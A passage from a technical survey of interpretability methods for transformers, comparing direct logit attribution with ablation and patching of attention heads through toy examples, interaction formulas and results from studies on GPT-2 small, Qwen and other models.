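The ablation must also zero the head's output before the output matrix mixes the heads together. Code that instead zeroes a slice of the attention module's final output removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026), a preprint that uses a controlled copying task, compared the two methods. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. A disagreement between DLA and ablation can therefore come from a programming error rather than a flaw in either measure.

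### Three toy cases

Three small examples show what happens when later components respond to an ablation. In each, the scale is fixed at 1, ablation replaces a head's output with zero, and the model's output is the sum of what the heads write in the direction of the right answer.

**Erasure** can make a head's DLA larger than its causal effect. Head A writes 2, and a later head E reads A's output and writes −0.75 times that amount, or −1.5, so the output is 0.5. A's DLA is 2. When A is ablated, E writes 0 and the output falls from 0.5 to 0, so A's effect is 0.5, a quarter of its DLA. In the formula, R(A) is the 1.5 that E stops subtracting.

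**Backup.** Head A writes 2, and a later head B makes up any shortfall by writing max(0, 2 − A). In the intact model, B writes 0 and the output is 2. If A is removed, B writes 2, so the output is still 2. Removing only B also leaves the output at 2. Both heads therefore have a single-ablation effect of 0, but removing both takes the output from 2 to 0.

Suppose an earlier head S steers the attention of head M, which can attend to two tokens with values +2 and −2. S makes M attend only to the +2 token, so M writes 2. Without S, M splits its attention evenly and the two values cancel. S writes nothing in the answer direction, so its DLA is 0, but its ablation effect is 2.

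| Case | Head | DLA | Single-ablation effect | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure | E | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup | B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Steering | S | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Steering | M | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two measures agree only for E, B and M, which have nothing after them. For other heads, the ablation effect can be larger or smaller than the DLA, and the size of the gap isn't enough to identify its cause. For example, either erasure or a backup could make the ablation effect smaller.

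The first two cases are variations on toy models by McGrath and colleagues, who used more extreme versions. In their erasure model, the later component cancels everything the first component writes, so the output is always zero. In their self-repair model, the output always stays at its original value. Ablating the first component has no effect in either model, however large its DLA is. They offered the models as simplified pictures of a trained network, where they had measured partial erasure and partial self-repair.

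The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small have a low direct logit attribution (DLA) for the same reason S does in the steering case, though they don't switch the name movers cleanly between two values.

### From single heads to sets

Single-head scores do not automatically give the effect of removing several heads together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a preprint, prove that the joint effect of a set C is

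effect(C) = Σ effect(h) + Σ I(T)

The first sum runs over the heads in C. The second runs over every subset T of two or more heads, and I(T) is the interaction of that subset. For a pair it is simply what is left over:

I(A, B) = effect(A, B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

In the toy cases, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.5 for erasure, 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 for the backup and 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 for steering. A positive value means that removing both heads does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that it does less.

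The single-ablation scores of a set of heads add up to the effect of removing the whole set if the interactions among those heads sum to zero. The scores predict the effect of removing any subset only if every interaction is zero. Getting every pair right means each two-head interaction must be zero, getting every triple right as well means each three-head interaction must also be zero, and so on for larger subsets.

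DLA can match ablation on every individual head and still give the wrong effect for removing several heads together. Suppose two heads each write 1, and a later MLP writes 2 only when both are missing. Each head has a DLA of 1, and removing either one alone lowers the output from 2 to 1, so its effect is also 1. Removing both makes the MLP write 2, so the output stays at 2. Adding the two scores predicts a drop of 2, but the actual drop is 0.

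DLA scores can also sum to the correct effect for a set of heads when they are wrong for the individual heads. If the scale is fixed and no component outside the set responds, removing the set takes away exactly the sum of its direct contributions. In all three toy cases, every later head that responds is itself in the set, so the DLA values sum to the joint effects of 0.5, 2 and 2. The single-ablation effects instead sum to −1, 0 and 4. The correct DLA total still doesn't explain how the heads produce it. In the steering case, for example, DLA assigns the entire 2 to M.

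In a trained model, intervening on a set of heads usually also changes the outputs of MLPs and heads outside the set. The preprint *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much their direct contributions change between prompts and sums these changes over a set. It explicitly does not assume that the individual values or their sum decompose the true effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and later components can be nonlinear. It uses the sums to choose which heads to test, then measures the effect by intervening on the whole set.

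### Where interactions come from

Heads do not interact when the output is a sum of separate functions, each depending on one head's write. This holds, for example, when everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant). In a transformer, heads interact whenever one head's write changes how a later component processes another's. The attention softmax, the product of attention weights and values, the MLP nonlinearity and normalisation can all cause this.

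Even patching a single head can involve an interaction when the replacement comes from another prompt, because the head's effect may depend on which prompt the rest of the model is processing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore distinguish corrupting a head in the clean run from restoring it in the corrupted run. For example, a unit might add 2 to the output only if heads P and Q are both active. If both are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the corrupted one, corrupting P in the clean run lowers the output by 2, but restoring P in the corrupted run does nothing because Q is still inactive. If the unit instead needs only one of the two heads, corrupting P has no effect and restoring it raises the output by 2.

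The same head can thus have an effect of 0 or 2, depending on the direction of the patch, so researchers have to specify which effect a head score should predict.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the two patches:

|gap| ≤ ‖change in the head‖ · ‖change in the rest‖ · maximum curvature

"The rest" is the part of the residual stream that bypasses the head, including the outputs of other heads in the same layer. Curvature is the largest second derivative of the output over the region that the patches span. The first two factors are small when the prompts are similar, and the third is small when the downstream computation is nearly affine.

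Their measurements on GPT-2 small agree with this. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two patches rank the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On indirect-object prompts whose corrupted version contains three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.509. The high correlation in the first case comes largely from the choice of prompts, so it doesn't show that the model is free of interactions in general.

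Tests on compiled transformers can be misleading for a related reason. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use its output to test circuit-finding methods because they know the right answer in advance. Tracr stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the gap was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A method that relies on single-head scores could do very well on such models and still fail on a trained one.

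### The same effects with different wiring

Accurate ablation effects for every head identify the heads that matter, but not the connections between them. In the steering case, S and M are connected, each has an effect of 2, and the output is 2. Two heads, P and Q, that don't affect each other have the same effects and output if both feed an MLP that writes 2 only when it receives both signals.

Testing the pair doesn't help, since removing both heads has an effect of 2 in each model and the interaction is −2. DLA does separate these two examples, because M writes to the output directly while P and Q do not. But a small change removes even that difference. Let P feed Q, let Q pass on a signal only when it receives one from P, and let the MLP write 2 only when it receives Q's signal:

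| | P and Q feed the MLP separately | P feeds Q, which feeds the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| DLA of P, Q and the MLP | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Effect of removing P, Q or the MLP alone | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Effect of removing any two or all three | 2 | 2 |
| Effect of blocking only the path from P to Q | 0 | 2 |

Zero-ablating any subset of heads gives the same result in both models, and so does DLA. Even together, these methods can't determine the graph. Path patching can distinguish the two models, as the last row shows.

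The same limit appears in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed the interaction between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 values were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. Negative values would be expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the other nine, but also if the two groups separately feed a later unit that needs both. Path patching, not the interactions, established the direction of the connections.

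A head that meets all the conditions affects the output only directly, because no later component responds to it. DLA and ablation then agree perfectly, but neither shows what the head reads or which earlier heads determine where it attends.

### A backup that looks irrelevant

In the backup case, both heads had a single-ablation effect of zero. Gong and colleagues ask whether some other measurement on the intact model could reveal the backup. Their first proposition rules this out for any score computed only from a head's activation in the intact model, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the head's single-ablation effect.

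The proof constructs a model with a primary set of components, a backup b and an irrelevant head n. A switch q equals 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed. Both heads have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. With 2 as the size of the contribution, the output is

output = base + 2 · [q + (1 − q) · b]

Head n doesn't appear in the formula, so it never has an effect. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any b, and its derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. When the primary set is removed (q = 0), the bracket equals b, and the backup supplies the entire contribution.

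| Measurement | Backup b | Irrelevant head n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of the output | 0 | 0 |
| Single-ablation effect | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation effect after removing the primary set | 2 | 0 |

Any score calculated from the first three rows must be the same for both heads, so neither more prompts of the same kind nor a better formula would separate them. Separating them requires an experiment with the primary set removed.

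This result proves that such models are possible, not that they are common or that training tends to produce them. The proof defines an output function directly and uses only one input, so it does not describe how a trained network would implement the switch. On varied prompts, a real backup may well have a visible score. In the toy case, if A wrote only 1.5 on some prompt, B would write 0.5, which would show up in its score. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute a little even in the intact model.

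The proposition also doesn't rule out every structural summary. The three facts don't include a head's weights, which might show that b can read the primary head's output. Such evidence would suggest b as a candidate for taking over when the primary head fails, but wouldn't establish that it does.

### The Möbius expansion

The second proposition describes what a researcher gains by removing the primary set first. It uses the Möbius expansion, a standard way of splitting the effect of a set into contributions from its subsets. For any set of heads T, the interaction is

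I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · effect(A)

where the sum runs over all subsets A of T and |T| is the number of heads in T. The alternating signs subtract everything that smaller subsets already account for. For one head, I is just its single-ablation effect. For three heads it is the joint effect, minus the effects of the three pairs, plus the three single effects. Adding up the interactions of all non-empty subsets gives back the joint effect exactly.

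In the backup case, I(A) and I(B) are both 0 and I(A, B) is 2, so the joint effect is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The whole effect comes from the interaction, which no single-head ablation can measure.

Now let S be the set removed first and u another head. Write effect(u | S) for the further drop in the output when u is removed after S. This is effect(S ∪ {u}) − effect(S). If both terms are expanded, every interaction that does not involve u appears twice and cancels. What remains is

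effect(u | S) − effect(u) = Σ I(R ∪ {u})

where the sum runs over all non-empty subsets R of S. The change in a head's effect therefore equals the sum of all interactions that link it to the removed set. In the backup case, B's effect rises from 0 to 2 once A is gone, and the change is exactly I(A, B).

Removing all the primary heads before testing B can reveal an effect that testing pairs misses. Suppose there are two primary heads, A₁ and A₂, and the output is 2 if at least one of A₁, A₂ and B is present, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so all single effects and pair interactions are zero. Removing all three has an effect of 2, which is entirely a three-way interaction. Testing B with each primary head in turn would therefore find no effect, but removing A₁ and A₂ together and then B gives the full effect of 2.

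One such comparison covers interactions of every order without measuring each one separately. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers being removed. Testing each of them takes one run with the name movers present and one with them absent, and two shared reference runs bring the total to 284 per set of prompts. However, the researcher has to choose in advance which heads to remove, and the result applies only to that choice.

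The proposition is an identity that follows from how the interactions are defined, so it holds for any model, and for any function of a set. It therefore provides no evidence that a particular head has any interactions. Interactions can also cancel. If u has an interaction of +1 with one head and −1 with another, and there is no three-way interaction, removing both heads leaves u's effect unchanged even though that effect depends on each of them.

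Gong and colleagues score each head by how much the size of its effect on the logits grows after the removal. A backup head that is completely dormant before the removal starts with an effect of zero, so its score is the size of its effect afterward. They tested the score on the known backup heads in GPT-2 small and on other models.

A head isn't necessarily a backup just because its effect grows when another head is removed. In the erasure case, removing E raises A's effect from 0.5 to 2, but A was active from the start and E was cancelling part of its write. Measuring DLA before and after the removal distinguishes erasure from backup. A's DLA stays at 2, whereas the DLA of the true backup B rises from 0 to 2.

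## Evidence read from the running model: direct logit attribution

DLA takes little compute because a single run of the intact model gives a score for every head. But the score equals a head's causal effect only under the conditions in the previous section, which trained transformers rarely meet exactly. To find out how much this matters, researchers compute DLA and then intervene on the same components. Some of these checks found no correlation between DLA and the measured effects, while in others, scores based on DLA picked out groups of heads that were clearly necessary to the model.

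### A head whose output later heads remove

The clearest failure of direct logit attribution is in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads that Neel Nanda trained for interpretability research. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six heads in layer 2 remove most of what one head in layer 0 writes. They call this erasure, and it resembles the toy case in which a later head subtracts part of what an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues had already speculated that some components clear old information from the residual stream because all components share its few dimensions (512 in GELU-4L).

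To track a head's output through the model, Janiak and colleagues used a projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²

Here b is the head's write and a is another vector, such as the residual stream in a later layer. The ratio is 1 if a contains the whole write, 0 if it contains none of it, and negative if a points the other way.

Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio for head 0.2 rose to about 1 when the head wrote to the residual stream, and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Heads 2.2 to 2.7 each cancelled part of head 0.2's output. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, so together they removed about 91% of what head 0.2 had written.

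The six heads might write the same thing regardless of head 0.2's output, so these ratios don't show that they respond to it. The researchers therefore subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91 and brought the median ratio for the erasing heads close to zero. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this connection. The ratio still fell in later layers, so later components probably contribute to the erasure too.

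DLA tends to give the writer and the erasers scores of opposite sign. The researchers took 30 text samples and compared the model's top two predictions at every position. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that depends on head 0.2. The erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.702 with head 0.2's, and on average the erasing heads removed 0.61 logits for every logit that DLA attributed to head 0.2. The sum over all heads is still correct, but it is a mistake to read head 0.2's score on its own as the head's effect on the output.

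Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which this mistake is easy to make. They looked for tokens whose output vectors align with what head 0.2 writes, and chose prompts that the model completes with such tokens. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Another was "I went to university at Michigan", which the model continues with "State". Head 0.2 had a substantial DLA on all four.

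Replacing head 0.2's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts hardly changed its direct logit attribution (DLA). The head therefore favours "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. The same replacement sharply changed the scores of the four other heads with the highest DLA on each prompt.

The test shows that head 0.2's score reflects a nearly constant write and has little to do with the prompt. The researchers recomputed the head's DLA, not the model's output, so the test doesn't measure how removing the head would affect the answer. They also picked the tokens to make DLA misleading and studied one head in one small model, so the result shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is. They advise averaging over prompts with different right answers, so that a constant preference for one token cancels out, and using activation patching alongside DLA. Subtracting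 the head's average write before projecting should also help, since this removes the constant part.

There is some evidence that early writes fade in general. In the single-author preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) inserted new writes into a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one made in the last third kept up to eight tenths. These writes were artificial rather than the outputs of trained heads, but the results suggest that projecting an early head's output straight onto the vocabulary is riskier than projecting a late head's.

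### A comparison with exact patching

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested DLA in a much larger model. Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 attention heads, read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. The model wrote each code one character at a time, so each decision was the choice of a single token. The first letter, for example, selects a broad clinical area. The measure of each decision was the logit of the chosen token minus the combined logit of its competitors.

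For ten first-letter decisions on one summary, Saha Roy replaced the output of each of the 1,600 heads, one at a time, with its average over the summary. Saha Roy used the exact effects of these replacements as the reference for faster scores, including DLA and first-order attribution, which estimates the same effects from the gradient.

| Score | Correlation with the exact effect | Share of the top 20 heads' effect that the score's own top 20 recovers |
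|---|---|---|
| DLA | About 0 (−0.11 to +0.07) | Not reported |
| First-order attribution, direct paths only | 0.36 | 48% |
| First-order attribution, all paths | 0.84 | 92% |

The middle row comes from a programming error. The code disconnected each head's output from the gradient calculation at every layer, which cut all routes through later attention layers and, according to Saha Roy, left only the direct path. Correcting this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.84 on the same heads and decisions. The difference gives a rough idea of how much correlation any score loses in this model when it leaves out what later heads do with a head's output.

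The sample is small, with ten decisions from one summary, and the measurements were noisy. Identical runs gave slightly different results, so single-head effects below about 0.14 logits couldn't be distinguished from zero. Only 71 to 397 heads per decision exceeded that level, so most of the 1,600 values were largely noise. Noise lowers the correlation for any score, but it can't be the main reason for DLA's result, because the corrected attribution had a correlation of 0.84 with the same measurements.

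The preprint also reports a median correlation of −0.32 between DLA and first-order attribution over the full set of decisions. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because the full run apparently used the faulty code, in which case the figure compares DLA with another score that covers only direct paths. Attribution also uses the head's average write as its reference point, while DLA uses zero. The sign is uncertain too, because the printed attribution formula gives a negative value to a head that supports the model's choice, whereas DLA gives it a positive one.

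DLA did better in a larger test of 1,959 decisions, each between a code and a similar one that the model had generated earlier. Across the heads that Saha Roy patched exactly, the DLA-based score had a median rank correlation of 0.40 with the exact effect, compared with 0.69 for first-order attribution. A screening step had selected these heads, so the result may not hold for all 1,600. The DLA-based score was also only about a quarter of the size of the exact effect.

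The errors depended on the layer. DLA put two heads in the last layer in the right order, with scores of 0.33 and 0.20 against exact effects of 0.63 and 0.31. But it gave only 0.05 to head 30.11, whose exact effect was 0.27. Head 30.11 attends back to the similar code that the model named earlier, and blocking that attention removed the head's entire effect on the decision. The head that makes this comparison with the earlier text would be easy to miss in a ranking by DLA.

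### High scores without large effects

A component with a high DLA can also be dispensable. In the preprint *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases in which a model working on matrix determinants or integration by parts gets the arithmetic right but writes a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. They replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and used DLA to measure how much each layer's MLP favoured the sign the model had written. In most of the five models they tested, the credit was concentrated in a few late layers.

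Agarwal and colleagues regard this evidence as correlational, so they followed it with ablations. Removing one layer's push towards the sign had almost no effect, except in the final layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing five high-scoring layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead in that model by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals, and in Qwen-2.5-72B by 2.52 logits on determinants. Each drop was larger than the drop from any of 40 random sets of five layers, so DLA had found layers that matter as a group.

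The same procedure failed in Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4-14B, where removing the layers together had almost no effect. In Phi, even replacing the fifteen layers with the highest DLA by their averages changed the sign's lead by only 1.34 logits, compared with a median lead of 17.8. Phi's DLA was spread over many layers, which might have warned of the failure, but Mistral gave no such warning because its DLA was concentrated in three layers.

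Agarwal and colleagues attribute such results to redundancy, where other layers make up for the missing ones. For the fifteen layers in Phi, mean ablation could be another reason, because it keeps any push towards a minus already in a layer's average.

The preprint also reports that zeroing attention heads one at a time changed the lead by at most 0.46 logits, and concludes that attention does not carry the sign. But removing single MLP layers also had almost no effect, even for layers that mattered in combination, so testing heads one at a time could have missed a group of heads that matter together.

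van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, reach a more general verdict. Their preprint studies a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They found 28 circuits for operators such as sine and logarithm by searching for small sets of components that preserve the prediction when everything else is ablated. They conclude that DLA mainly captures correlational features and is not well suited to finding circuits.

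This result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because the circuits lie in the model's encoder. The encoder turns the data into an internal representation, from which a separate decoder computes the logits. Encoder components therefore have no direct path to the output, and a DLA score for one of them would ignore everything the decoder does.

### Contributions that cancel

A long list of direct contributions can make a prediction look more complicated than it is, even when every contribution is correct. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP units and individual dimensions of a head's output. When he added up their absolute values, a single prediction seemed to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 of these components. But many of the contributions cancel. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token were a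 median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.

In Oskin's main model, 53 components accounted for 90% of a prediction, measured against the net total. He then used interventions to look for smaller sets. Removing 13 components changed the prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. Eight components were enough to produce the same token when all the others at that position were set to zero, but eight random components did not do so on any of 115 predictions.

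These tests are stronger evidence than a list of scores because they test whole sets of components against matched controls. But Oskin removed components only at the position where the model makes its prediction, and left the computation at all earlier positions intact. A few components can be enough for the last step of a computation without being the whole circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, a similar test could miss the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, because they act at earlier tokens.

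### Scoring retrieval heads by what they write

The best case for a DLA-type score comes from retrieval heads, which bring information from earlier in a long prompt into the answer. Researchers usually look for these heads by checking where they attend. One common score counts how often the token a head attends to most is both in the relevant passage and the token the model generates. This works when the answer is copied verbatim from the passage, but it misses a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", the name the question asks for.

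*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* proposes a score, LOCOS, that measures what the head writes instead. For each source position j, it projects the head's write from that position onto the output vector u(y) of the correct answer token:

φ(j) = u(y) · [A(i,j) · O V x(j)]

This is DLA for a single logit, split by source position and without the normalisation scale. LOCOS then compares the relevant passage with the rest of the prompt. If the passage has n of the prompt's N tokens, the score for one step of the answer is

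Σ φ(j) inside the passage − n/(N − n) · Σ φ(j) outside it

The factor n/(N − n) scales the second sum down to the length of the passage. The final score averages over all steps where the model generates a correct answer token, in trials where it answers mostly correctly. The subtraction removes any preference for the answer token that comes equally from every position. So a head like 0.2 in GELU-4L, whose output hardly depends on the text, should score low unless it attends mainly to the passage.

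An illustration in the preprint shows how the score differs from one based on attention. One head puts 0.30 of its attention on a phrase in the passage but writes nothing in the direction of the answer, so its contribution is about 0. Another puts only 0.08 of its attention there but contributes 1.3. LOCOS therefore ranks the second head above the first, while a ranking by attention does the reverse.

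The researchers ranked heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the relevant passage share few or no words, and tested the rankings on 800 separate trials. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with the average query over 50 trials. The head still produces output, but the current question no longer guides where it attends. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's answer with the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation.

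| How the researchers chose the heads | ROUGE-L of Qwen3-8B after ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Same comparison of passage and rest, with attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Token matching on literal retrieval prompts | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa prompts | 0.337 |
| At random | Between 0.358 and 0.402 across all set sizes |

Ablating just the top five heads by LOCOS already reduced the score to 0.321, while ablating the top five by token matching left it at 0.406 or 0.428, slightly above the original level.

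The second row of the table is the most informative comparison, because that score differs from LOCOS only in ignoring what the head writes. On Qwen3-32B, the gap was larger, with ROUGE-L after ablation at 0.077 for LOCOS and 0.346 for attention alone. The two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better, and ablating its top 20 heads reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. The paper concludes that including the write makes the score more reliable across models, but not that it always finds more important heads.

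### Controls and limits of the retrieval result

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so ablating them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the passage. Performance stayed near its original level, as it did when they ablated random heads.

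This control is only partly convincing. The preprint's own analysis shows that a head that attends to the passage and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score. The control group may therefore contain such heads, and ablating them should not reduce performance.

Other results make it more likely that the heads do retrieve information. With the same heads ablated, the models still recalled well-known facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as before, so the ablation had not broken them in general. Ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, two other benchmarks that require facts from a long text. But ablating the heads also reduced literal retrieval in five of the six models, so they are not specific to non-literal retrieval. On MuSiQue, the heads chosen by token matching mattered more than the LOCOS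 heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

These ablations are evidence that the 50 heads together matter for retrieval on these prompts, which is a group version of the first of the four claims a head score may have to support. They don't show that each head matters. The researchers also ran activation patching on one head at a time, restoring its output from the normal prompt in a run where the passage was missing or scrambled. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of LOCOS's top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

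The disagreement in Gemma-3-12B includes several heads in layer 0 that LOCOS ranks highly. The preprint suggests that either their scores are an artefact of the direct path, as in GELU-4L, or other heads compensate when a single one is missing. The second explanation fits ablation better than the patching used in the preprint, because restoring one of several interchangeable heads should bring the answer back.

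Nor do the results identify all the heads involved, which would take tests of faithfulness and completeness, or show which heads feed which.

The evidence for what the heads compute is at most suggestive. According to the preprint, a non-literal retrieval head turns what it reads into the answer through its value and output matrices. But the head reads from the residual stream, where an earlier component may already have written information about "Yuki" at the position of "Eiffel Tower". The retrieval head would then only need to copy that information, and the LOCOS score would be the same. To distinguish these two cases, a researcher would have to trace what feeds the head's values, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching.

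### Trained translators

Several researchers have tried to improve on the direct projection by accounting for how later layers usually change a component's output. The tuned lens does this with a translator for each layer, made up of a matrix A and a constant vector b. The translator is trained so that applying it to the residual stream at that layer, then projecting onto the vocabulary, approximates the model's final prediction. To apply this to one head, a researcher replaces u · a(h) with u · A a(h).

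Such a translator can correct for the typical scale of the residual stream and for roughly linear changes made by later layers, but not for nonlinear changes in the MLPs. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tested the correction by ablation in Gemma-3-27B, the model in which LOCOS had done worse than attention alone. The corrected score closed much of that gap when many heads were ablated, but when only a few were, the uncorrected score identified more important heads. The corrected score also ranked highly two heads in layer 11 that the direct projection had missed, though the researchers treat these only as candidates.

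Oskin leaves out the vocabulary when both components are in the middle of the model. The correlation between the two was −0.02 when he projected the writer's output onto the vocabulary and described the reader in the terms of its own layer. It rose to +0.28 when he described both in the terms of the reader's layer, and the result beat a random control in 76% of cases. Projecting onto the vocabulary can therefore hide a connection, although a correlation of 0.28 is modest evidence of one.

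The preprint *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies how models that take both images and text count objects, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its HeadLens method isolates one head's output, applies a trained translator, projects the result onto the vocabulary and lists the ten highest-ranked tokens. The researchers use these tokens, together with where the head attends, to describe the head's role.

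The evidence that some of these heads matter does come from an intervention. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, and patched each of the model's 784 heads from one image to the other. For 43 heads, patching changed the logit difference by more than the threshold of 0.05. Some of these, which the researchers call routing heads, attend strongly to the image and decode to number words. Others, which they call aggregation heads, also decode to numbers but attend mostly to the text.

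The patching supports the claim that individual heads affect the count, but it doesn't test the roles assigned to those heads, which rest on attention patterns and decoded words. For example, Che and colleagues call head 23.19 a difficulty-aware head. Its decoded tokens include "no" and "unnecessary" for images with one dot, and Chinese words for "difficult" and "impossible" for larger numbers. But images with more dots are also harder to count, so patching between them changes both the number and the difficulty. Testing this role would require images that differ in difficulty but contain the same number of dots, and a prediction about how the output should change.

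The translator adds further uncertainty because a tuned-lens translator normally learns from the complete residual stream, and one head's output is only a small part of that. It also adds the same constant b for every head, so some of the decoded words could come from the translator rather than the head. Che and colleagues write that the method reveals "the authentic contribution of each head", but showing this would require intervening on the decoded content.

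They did intervene to improve the model, by fine-tuning it on simple images, training its attention to focus on objects and sharpening the attention of the routing and aggregation heads. Accuracy on a set of realistic images rose from 73.48% to 84.83%, with sharpening adding the last 2.49 percentage points. This suggests that these heads are useful places to intervene when the model miscounts, but it doesn't show that the decoded words describe what the heads compute, because sharpening could also help if the heads had different roles.

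## Evidence from structure: attention patterns, weights and groups of heads

Like many researchers, Che and colleagues described heads partly by where they attend. Attention patterns are easy to plot, and a head's weights can be studied without a prompt. But both describe the head's structure, which can be a poor guide to its effect on the output, as with the attention-based scores for retrieval heads.

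### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with models older than today's transformers. They processed the words of a text in order with a recurrent network, then used a single attention layer to average the resulting vectors. Researchers often presented the attention weights as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

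Jain and Wallace compared the attention on each word with the gradient of the output and with the change in the output after deleting the word. Attention's average rank correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task, and the two other measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and found that shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. In one negative film review, the model's attention was mostly on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when they moved the attention to other words, mainly "was".

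Wiegreffe and Pinter published a reply the same year. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, cite it for the view that such results do not completely invalidate the methods they are used to criticise. There are two good reasons to accept that view. The attention weights and the rest of the model develop together in training, so weights inserted afterwards may be ones the model would never produce. And even if a different pattern would have led to the same answer, the original pattern may still have contributed to it.

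Jain and Wallace's comparisons suggest a more specific cause. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that encodes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. A recurrent network mixes information between words, so attention to a position isn't necessarily attention to the word there. The same is true of transformers. In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads attend to "went" but collect the position of the first "John".

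### Copying scores

Weights can show what a head would write if it attended to a given token. Suppose a head puts all its attention on token t. Without normalisation and MLPs, its effect on the logits is column t of the matrix

M = U O V E

where E contains the embedding of every token and U the output vectors. In a copying head, attending to a token raises that token's own logit, so the diagonal entries of M are mostly positive.

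M has about 50,000 rows and columns in GPT-2 small, so researchers condense it to one number. Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues λ:

copying score = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

An eigenvalue is positive when the head turns some combination of tokens into a positive multiple of the same combination. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative.

A high copying score doesn't guarantee that the head copies every token. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, attending to the first might change the two tokens' logits by −1 and +3, and attending to the second might change them by −2 and +4. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum, even though attending to the first token lowers its own logit and raises the other's.

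The copying test that Wang and colleagues applied to the name movers is closely related, but it starts from the residual stream after the first MLP. Neither version measures where the head attends on a particular prompt or how much it contributes there, so a dormant backup head that would copy names if it attended to them could score as high as an active name mover.

### Composition scores and the projection kernel

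The composition score rates a pair of heads. Let W be the earlier head's matrix OV, and W′ a matrix of the later head. Then

composition score = ‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ · ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. To find out whether the later head could pick up the earlier head's write through its values, researchers use the later head's own OV matrix as W′. For an effect on where the later head attends, they use its combined query-key matrix, from either the query or the key side. The score is high when the earlier head writes strongly in directions that the later head reads strongly.

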